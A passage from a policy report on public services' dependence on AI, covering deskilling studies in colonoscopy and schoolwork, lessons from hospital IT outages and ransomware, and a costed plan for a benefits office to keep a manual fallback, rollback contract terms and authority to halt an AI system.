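The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. When it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may last only while doctors still use AI for some of their work. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, is among those proposing this milder reading.

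The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had no measurable gain from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered 4,712 matched patients but only one hospital. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

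The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found more invasive cancers without the AI, and suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and thinks unmeasured differences between patients are a more likely cause. But such differences would also make the team's finding about unaided skill less certain.

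Learning with AI may even help some beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. Overall, lasting harm to experienced doctors looks less likely than it did after the Polish study, but nobody has yet run the randomised crossover trial that Budzyń and colleagues called for.

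### Turkish pupils who practised with a chatbot

The colonoscopy studies concern people who already had a skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested whether AI stops people from acquiring one, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 in which a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems, and then they sat an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

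The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. One group had only books and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. A third had a version that was given the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but not the full answer.

| Practice method | Practice score | Exam score |
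|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower in the exam than those who had never had AI. The most common message they sent was "What is the answer?" When the researchers repeatedly asked the chatbot this question, it answered correctly only about half the time. However, its reasoning errors on a practice problem did not clearly lower pupils' scores on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch" instead of working through the problems themselves.

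Pupils with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the hint version believed they had done better in the exam than they had. A school that judged its AI tutor by pupils' opinions would therefore have missed the problem.

### Can designers prevent dependence?

The hint version removed most or all of the harm, which is good evidence that dependence comes partly from how the tool is designed. But students who used it did no better on the exam than those who used books and notes, even though it more than doubled their practice scores. The true effect on exam scores could be anything from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of two. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the correct solutions, because the same version had both.

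The result may be hard to reproduce in ordinary schools. Teachers had to supply solutions and likely mistakes for each of the 57 practice problems. Staff also watched the classes to make sure nobody opened another website. A pupil doing homework can switch from a chatbot that gives hints to one that gives answers.

A plain chatbot does not always impede learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some of them with ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored higher when tested without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The experiment randomised access to AI but not how students used it, so those who used it as a tutor may simply have been more motivated.

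Hints suit schools, where pupils are meant to do the work themselves, but they would not suit the purpose of AI in most public services. A benefits office, for example, usually buys AI to reduce caseworkers' work. If the AI made caseworkers reason through each claim before it showed an answer, they would keep more of their skill but save less time. The colonoscopy tool also points directly to the suspected growth, because a doctor needs to see it immediately during the examination.

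### What hospital computer failures show

The studies of doctors and pupils measure individuals. The closest evidence on what happens when a whole service loses its technology comes from hospitals whose computers have failed. Most of these failures are short. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites an emergency department that lost its electronic records 12 times in 20 months, for about five hours each time.

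Even short failures slow care. According to research cited in *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, patients affected by a records outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital after surgery. Switching to paper also introduces errors. When a critical-care unit in London lost its system, staff moved all prescriptions to paper charts. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) compared the charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy warning, even though pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts.

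A Swedish county had a longer failure in November 2017, when a planned 44-hour update went wrong and left three emergency departments without electronic records for a total of 96 hours. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019), in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, were already measuring workload there. All three departments wrote their notes on paper, but they had different ways of keeping track of patients:

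| Hospital | How staff tracked patients | Usual median stay | Median stay during the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Digital list on a local network | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Norrköping | No substitute | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Motala | Whiteboard | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

At Norrköping, the number of patients per bed more than doubled, and staff were too busy to fill in the workload questionnaires. A whiteboard may have prevented similar delays at Motala, but Motala was also much smaller and had an extra doctor whose only job was to sort arriving patients by urgency, so Wretborn and colleagues do not claim to know which measure helped. The new software failed because the servers lacked capacity. Clinical staff had suggested a full-scale test beforehand, but the organisation rejected it for lack of resources.

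Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment, cause the longest disruptions. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studies their effects using records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. McGlave and colleagues counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 in an earlier manuscript. According to the published paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. In-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already in hospital when an attack began.

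*Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* covers a study of 15 hospitals hit by ransomware. Their emergency visits fell by 8% in the first week and 16% in the second, and took up to eight weeks to return to normal.

### How far an outage resembles a rollback

In some ways an outage is worse than a rollback. A ransomware attack can take away records, scans and test results all at once, whereas an agency that withdraws an AI system normally keeps its other software. The agency can also often choose the date of a rollback and finish urgent cases beforehand. The rise in deaths is therefore weak evidence about the danger of switching off a tool that drafts notes or ranks claims. Still, the attacks suggest that people whose cases are already under way need attention first.

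A rollback is harder in other ways, mainly because it lasts longer. Linköping brought in an extra doctor, nurse and assistant nurse during the failure, which few hospitals could afford for half a year. Backlogs also keep growing during a rollback. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and can decide only 800 without its AI. A one-day outage leaves 40 claims waiting, which staff can clear with a little overtime. After six months the backlog is 5,200 claims, or six and a half weeks' work for the whole office.

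Hospitals in trouble can also send patients elsewhere. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in most of the patients displaced by an attack, with no rise in deaths among those they admitted. But the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2023) describes a study that found more pressure on emergency departments next to an attacked hospital. If a national benefits agency withdraws its AI, no neighbouring agency can take its claims.

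The recovery times are the figures least applicable to a rollback. They measure the weeks from the start of an attack until patient numbers returned to normal, and by then most hospitals had probably restored their computers. In a rollback the AI does not come back, so an agency needs to know how long its staff would take to reach an acceptable standard without it. It can't learn that from an outage of a few days. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* describes a longer outage, the three-week failure of an NHS pathology system in 2016, but that also ended with the return of the electronic system.

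### Four kinds of dependence

After years of using AI, a service may have lost its staff's skill, the staff themselves, or the data and procedures for manual work. The public may also have come to expect the AI's speed or convenience. Skill is the only one of these areas in which researchers have directly measured the effect of removing AI.

The evidence that relying on AI harms skill is mixed for experienced doctors and stronger for learners, at least when the AI gives them answers. New staff are therefore a particular concern. A caseworker who decided claims by hand for ten years may need only some practice after a rollback, but one who joined after the AI arrived may never have learned how. This is an inference from studies of pupils and doctors, because there do not seem to be comparable studies of benefits or child protection staff.

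The effect of losing staff is also an inference, though arithmetic supports it. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If a screening service cut its reading staff by the same share, returning to the old method would take about 79% more reading time than the remaining staff could provide. Radiologists take years to train, so the service could not fill the gap quickly with money alone. During the Swedish computer failure, the share of staff reports at Motala that rated workload as high rose from 23% to 41%, even though the department had all its usual staff and an extra doctor.

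Researchers have studied how data and procedures are lost when electronic records fail, but not when AI is removed. The best evidence is the delays at Norrköping and the prescribing errors in London. An AI system could create the same weakness in a way that is harder to notice. If it has read claimants' payslips for three years, the welfare office may no longer have a current form for recording earnings by hand, or anyone responsible for updating the instructions.

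The evidence for changed expectations is the weakest, and all of it comes from staff. *No paper, but the same routines* reports interviews with doctors at two Norwegian hospitals that had given up paper records. One senior doctor estimated that paper had provided perhaps 80–90% of the information needed at night, while the electronic system provided nearly all of it. Most of the doctors were now frightened by the thought of an outage, although none had seen one harm a patient. They used to work with incomplete information almost every night, but had come to consider it dangerous.

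The public may react the same way. A patient who has renewed prescriptions without an appointment could resent having to book one again, which would make it politically harder to halt the system. But people do not always want to keep an AI system, as the Korean parents' petition showed. An agency could find out how people react by comparing complaints and abandoned applications before and after a planned pause.

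## How a service keeps a way back

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a week (all figures here are invented). Each claim takes 20 minutes to decide by hand, so the office needs about 95 staff working 35 hours a week. With AI, it keeps 30 staff, who spend about six minutes checking each claim. If the office switches the AI off, those 30 can decide 3,150 claims a week by hand, so the backlog grows by 6,850 a week.

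After four weeks, 27,400 claims are waiting, and a new claimant can expect a decision in about nine weeks. Switching the AI back on does not clear the queue, because new claims take up all the staff's time. If everyone works 10% overtime, the office clears an extra 1,000 claims a week and catches up after another 27 weeks.

### Four ways to limit the backlog

**Partial rollback** takes the least work if the fault allows it. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a quarter of claims, and only its refusals look unreliable. Staff could decide those 2,500 claims by hand and still have nearly two minutes to check each approval. There would be no backlog, but the office would miss more overpayments. Partial rollback would not help if the AI were misreading everyone's payslips.

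Priority rules change which claimants wait but don't reduce the number waiting. Suppose 2,000 claims a week come from people facing eviction or without any income. If staff decide those first, urgent claimants get an answer within the week, but only 1,150 decisions a week remain for everyone else. After four weeks, an ordinary claimant faces a wait of 24 weeks instead of nine. Even one minute of sorting per claim would take the time needed for 500 decisions, so the claim form should already ask about urgency.

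**Trained reserves** are people in other jobs who can still decide claims. Twenty of them working at 80% of normal speed would add 1,680 decisions a week. Giving each of them one day's practice a month would take about as much staff time as one full-time post, or £40,000 a year. Their usual work would go undone during a halt.

**Temporary automatic payment** means continuing to pay people without a fresh decision. If half of the claims are renewals, the office could extend them for eight weeks at the old rate and let staff concentrate on new claims. If 3% of those people no longer qualify and each receives £100 a week, every week of the halt costs £120,000. The office may need legal authority to pay in this way. It should also decide beforehand to write the money off, since recovering it would put claimants in debt for the office's own fault.

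During the pandemic, US states kept almost everyone on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, without the usual renewals. States resumed renewals in 2023, and more than 20 million people lost coverage as states worked through the backlog, most for procedural reasons such as missing paperwork.

| Measure | Weekly growth in backlog | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,850 | Everyone waits |
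| People decide the refusals | 0 | Less checking of approvals |
| Urgent claims first | 6,850 | Much longer waits for other claimants |
| 20 reserves | 5,170 | £40,000 a year, and their usual work during a halt |
| Automatic extension of renewals | 1,850 | £120,000 for each week of the halt, and the checks still to do |
| Reserves and automatic extension | 170 | Both of the above |

### Keeping the manual process alive

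These measures assume that staff can still decide a claim in 20 minutes. The evidence on lost skill is mixed for experienced workers, but a caseworker hired after the AI arrived may never have decided a claim alone. The office can prevent this by always having staff decide a share of claims without AI. If that share were 5%, each caseworker would decide about 17 such claims a week, and the office would need just over three extra posts in total. If the office picks the claims at random, it can also use them as a current benchmark for the AI's error rate.

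The Japanese hospital that put AI in only half of its colonoscopy rooms did a larger share of its work without AI and had no measured loss of skill, but that does not show that 5% is enough for caseworkers. Deciding some claims without AI also raises a fairness problem, because those claimants may wait longer or get a less accurate decision.

Regular drills test the parts of the fallback that individual practice does not, such as logins, forms, telephone scripts and the handover of half-finished cases. Google has run company-wide exercises since 2006 in which engineers disable real systems.

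The benefits office could run a useful drill by switching the AI off for a day, without warning most of the staff, and measuring how many claims they decide and how many they get wrong. If each claim took 30 minutes instead of 20, the 30 staff could decide only 2,100 a week, and every figure in the backlog plan would be too optimistic. A one-day drill will not show how people cope with months of extra work, but catching up afterwards takes only about 137 hours of overtime, costing £5,000.

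The office can also delay its staff cuts. Keeping the other 65 caseworkers for six months after the AI reaches full use would cost £1.3 million, and they could spend that time rechecking the AI's decisions to provide the evidence for the last gate. A cheaper option would be to cut the posts a third at a time, with the system passing a further check before each cut. Documented cases of agencies deliberately keeping their old capacity in this way are hard to find. South Korean schools had a fallback by accident, because they still owned printed textbooks when the AI ones lost their official status.

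### Expiry dates

With an expiry date, the AI stops by default, so someone has to make the case for continuing it rather than for stopping it. Utah's agreements, for example, last 12 months, and the state may extend them twice.

A contract can also help a service keep a way back. Australian agencies can adapt the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* when they buy AI as an online service. It has an optional clause that sets a fixed term with no automatic renewal, and only the agency can extend the term.

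However, the buyer has to decide whether to renew well before the contract expires. Under a standard UK exit schedule, it must ask for help with leaving at least four months before expiry. In a 12-month contract, that leaves at most eight months of evidence, and less if appeals are slow. An expiry date also won't end the use of a poor system if the office has no fallback, because officials will renew the contract to avoid a queue of 6,850 claims a week.

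### Records and money for redress

To correct past decisions, an office has to know which version of the system made each one. Suppose a faulty version handles a tenth of the office's claims for three weeks during a staged rollout. If each record includes the version, staff need to recheck 3,000 claims, which takes 1,000 hours. If the records don't include it, staff have to recheck all 30,000, which would occupy the whole office for more than nine weeks.

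A full record of a decision would include the AI system's version, its instructions and settings, the information it received, its output, and whether a person changed the result. The date alone is not enough to identify the version, because two versions often run side by side during a rollout. US veterans' hospitals could not find notes written with AI because nothing in the record marked them.

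Template contracts cover only part of this. Australia's template requires logs of the system's decisions and outputs. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the supplier to keep the logs it controls for the whole contract and then hand them over, which is better than the six months in the EU's AI Act. Neither template requires the supplier to attach a version number to each decision, so the agency should add that requirement itself.

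The agency should also check what the supplier will delete. Under the Australian template, the supplier destroys the agency's AI datasets by default when the contract ends, unless they count as official Commonwealth records. The Digital Transformation Agency, which drafted the template, warns buyers to consider whether this is appropriate. It often won't be for a welfare agency, because a fault may come to light years later.

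Redress also needs money. Suppose that in one year out of ten, a fault causes 100 extra wrong refusals a week and goes unnoticed for 20 weeks. If it costs £1,000 per person to find, correct and compensate for these errors, on top of the benefits owed, the bill is £2 million. The office should therefore set aside £200,000 a year. Hospitals in England similarly pay yearly contributions into a shared scheme that covers negligence claims. Most of the delay in Robodebt's redress came from concealment, which a fund would not have prevented.

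The office cannot assume that its supplier will pay. Under the European Commission's clauses, the supplier covers claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". That might not cover a claimant whom the AI wrongly refused.

### What a supplier should have to do

Most agencies rent their AI, so their ability to roll it back depends partly on the contract. Published contract templates are a starting point, but they bind nobody until a buyer and a supplier sign them.

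| Term | Australian template | EU clauses | UK exit schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | At least 90 days | New documents after each substantial change, but no advance notice | Not covered |
| Earlier versions | Optional duty to keep them and roll back, for customised systems only | None | Not covered |
| Emergency stop | A control that the buyer can use | A "stop" button or similar | Not covered |
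| Data | Machine-readable copy on request | Datasets in a common format chosen by the buyer | Information needed for a replacement service |
| Help with exit | Buyer fills in the period; three months is the usual default | No general duty | Up to 12 months after the contract ends |

The Australian template requires a supplier to give 90 days' notice of each change, describing the change and its likely effect on performance. The change must also pass the same acceptance tests as the original system. These requirements cover error corrections too, which is awkward because a separate clause requires the supplier to repair faults within days. Buyers should exempt urgent repairs and security fixes but still require same-day notice of them.

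The supplier also needs the agency's written approval to use an underlying model that the contract does not name. If the agency refuses, the remedy is to terminate the contract. This protects the agency from an unwanted model but does not let it keep its current model.

The Australian rollback clause leaves blanks for how many earlier versions the supplier must keep and for how long. Both should depend on how long faults take to appear. If appeals take six months, keeping the old version for three months is of little use. The clause is missing from the set of clauses for off-the-shelf products, whose buyers have the least control over updates.

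The supplier, as well as the agency, can trigger an emergency stop. The clauses for off-the-shelf systems require a supplier that learns of an AI incident or hazard to stop the system at once. A benefits office could therefore lose its AI without having decided to, and would need its fallback the same day. But under the clauses for customised systems, a supplier that reasonably believes stopping would cause greater, irreversible harm must contact the agency immediately to agree on what to do.

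To prepare for leaving a system, the buyer should ask for a machine-readable export for the next piece of software and a list of open claims, with their deadlines and evidence, for caseworkers. The buyer should also test the export in a drill.

*Call-Off Schedule 10 (Exit Management)*, from the Government Commercial Agency, the UK's central purchasing body, has the most detailed exit terms of the three. The supplier must produce an exit plan within three months of the contract's start and normally update it every six months. The plan must cover training, documents and a timetable for the transfer. The buyer can take the work back itself instead of moving to another company. Twelve months of help might be long enough to hire and train 65 caseworkers, but three months would not be. The schedule was not written for AI, however, and much of the help consists of keeping the existing service running,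 which is no use if that service is making unlawful decisions.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update to the clauses minor and finds that its commentary offers little help with putting them into practice. The lack of a rollback duty supports his criticism, because a buyer could adopt every clause and still have no right to return to an earlier version that worked.

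### When the earlier version no longer exists

Even with a good rollback clause, a service can't return to an earlier model if the company that made it has retired it. OpenAI stops accepting requests to a model through its standard interface after the model's shutdown date. The first version of GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on the company's developer forum. It will have been available for 16 months, which is shorter than many public contracts.

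Companies give different amounts of notice before they retire an AI model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows six months' notice for a group of audio models that will be retired in January 2027. An older version of the policy at Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, promised at least 60 days for models in general release. A supplier that builds on a model with 60 days' notice cannot be sure of giving its own customers the 90 days in the Australian template. Microsoft also reserves the right to give less notice if a model has a security or compliance problem.

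Large customers can get more time. Microsoft plans to retire GPT-4.1 from its commercial cloud in October 2026 but keep it available to US government customers until October 2027. A school district is unlikely to win such an extension alone, but a national purchasing body might.

Suppose the benefits office moves to a new model because the supplier is about to retire the old one, and two months later finds that the new one wrongly refuses claims. The office can't go back, because the old model is no longer available. It could try the supplier's next model or a competitor's, but either would have to start with a silent trial. For at least the next few weeks, the office has to choose between partial rollback and manual work. It therefore needs its strongest fallback just after a forced change of model, so that is a bad time to cut staff.

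It is safest to compare the two models while both are available. The office can run the new one on live claims without acting on its answers, and have staff recheck the cases where the two disagree. With 10,000 claims a week, even 60 days is ample for this, but it is too short to learn how appeals turn out, so the office should keep using the old model for some claims until the last permitted day. It should also save the old model's answers to a fixed set of test cases, since nobody can generate them later.

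An agency can avoid having a supplier retire the model it uses by running one with downloadable weights on its own servers. It then controls when to change versions, but it has to pay for hardware, security and maintenance staff. The Australian template mentions the option of placing the supplier's source code with a third party, but this is weaker protection because the code for a benefits tool, for example, will not run if it depends on a model that another company has switched off.

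### Who should be able to order a halt

A halt needs to be fast because the harm continues while people deliberate. In the office's bad year, each day of delay adds 20 wrong refusals.

| Who decides | Incentive | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Project team | Wants the project to succeed | Hours |
| Independent committee | No stake in the project, but may be too cautious | Days, or a month if it waits for its next meeting |
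| Regulator | Protects the public, but must be able to defend its order in court | Weeks to years |
| Minister | Wants to avoid blame and protect promised savings | Hours once persuaded, but persuasion can take years |

The project team knows the system best and can act first, but halting it may look like admitting that the team's work has failed. A committee is better placed to judge the evidence, as the monitoring board did in the 1989 heart-drug trial. But the committee needs the power to suspend a system, which Utah's medical licensing board lacked when most of its members called for a suspension of the Doctronic pilot.

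Regulators can force an agency to stop using a system, which nobody inside the agency can reliably do. But they usually learn of problems late, and a court can overturn their orders, as one did with the ban on Austria's job-seeker model. Ministers have the widest power but have used it least consistently. Amsterdam's alderman ended Smart Check within weeks of being advised to, while Australian ministers kept Robodebt going for years.

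A sensible arrangement would make the system easier to stop than to restart. The manager on duty could pause the AI for up to three working days without asking anyone. The committee would then decide whether to extend the pause, and the project team could not restart the system without the committee's consent. The regulator would receive a report of every pause and could also order a pause itself. A minister could end the project at any time, but could overrule the committee to keep it running only if the decision and the reasons were public.

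Nervous managers may pause the system too often. At the benefits office, a three-day pause would leave 4,110 claims to catch up on, at a cost of about £15,000 in overtime. If the system were faulty, the pause would prevent 60 wrong refusals, worth £60,000 at £1,000 each. Weighing the cost of a needless pause against the cost of missed harm, the manager should pause once the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. This threshold would be somewhat higher if it included the harm that the delay does to claimants. Managers also need to know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable false alarm.

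### Does the fallback use up the savings?

Critics of such precautions object that an agency buys AI to save staff time, and that a fallback means paying the staff anyway. They are right about a complete fallback. Cutting 65 posts saves the office £2.6 million a year. If the AI costs £600,000, the net saving is £2 million, which is less than the cost of keeping all 65 people on standby.

A limited fallback costs much less:

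| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 5% of claims decided by hand | £130,000 |
| Practice for 20 reserves | £40,000 |
| Two one-day drills | £10,000 |
| Fee for keeping an earlier version | £50,000 |
| Redress fund | £200,000 |
| **Total** | **£430,000** |

These items cost £2.15 million over five years. Delaying the staff cuts by six months adds £1.3 million. One four-week halt, with reserves working and renewals extended automatically, adds about £550,000 in overpayments and overtime. The total is £4 million, so the office keeps £6 million of its £10 million saving.

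The result depends heavily on how much the AI saves after its own cost. If the AI cost £2.2 million a year instead of £600,000, the net saving over five years would be only £2 million, half the cost of the precautions. The office might be tempted to drop them, but claimants would then bear the risk through late payments and wrong refusals. An AI system that saves money only if it has no fallback is a poor purchase for a service that people cannot do without, though it may suit work that can wait, such as sorting old files.

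The objection is also stronger for small or highly specialised services. A council with three caseworkers has no spare staff to train as reserves, and a hospital cannot keep a pool of idle radiologists. Neighbouring councils could share reserves, unless they all depend on the same AI supplier and would need them in the same week. Where sharing is not possible, the service can limit the AI to a share of work that its remaining staff could take back. If the benefits office could add 20 reserves but could not extend payments automatically, it could decide 4,830 claims a week by hand. To avoid any backlog after a halt, it would have to keep about 49 more caseworkers for the other 5,170 claims, and would lose most of the saving.
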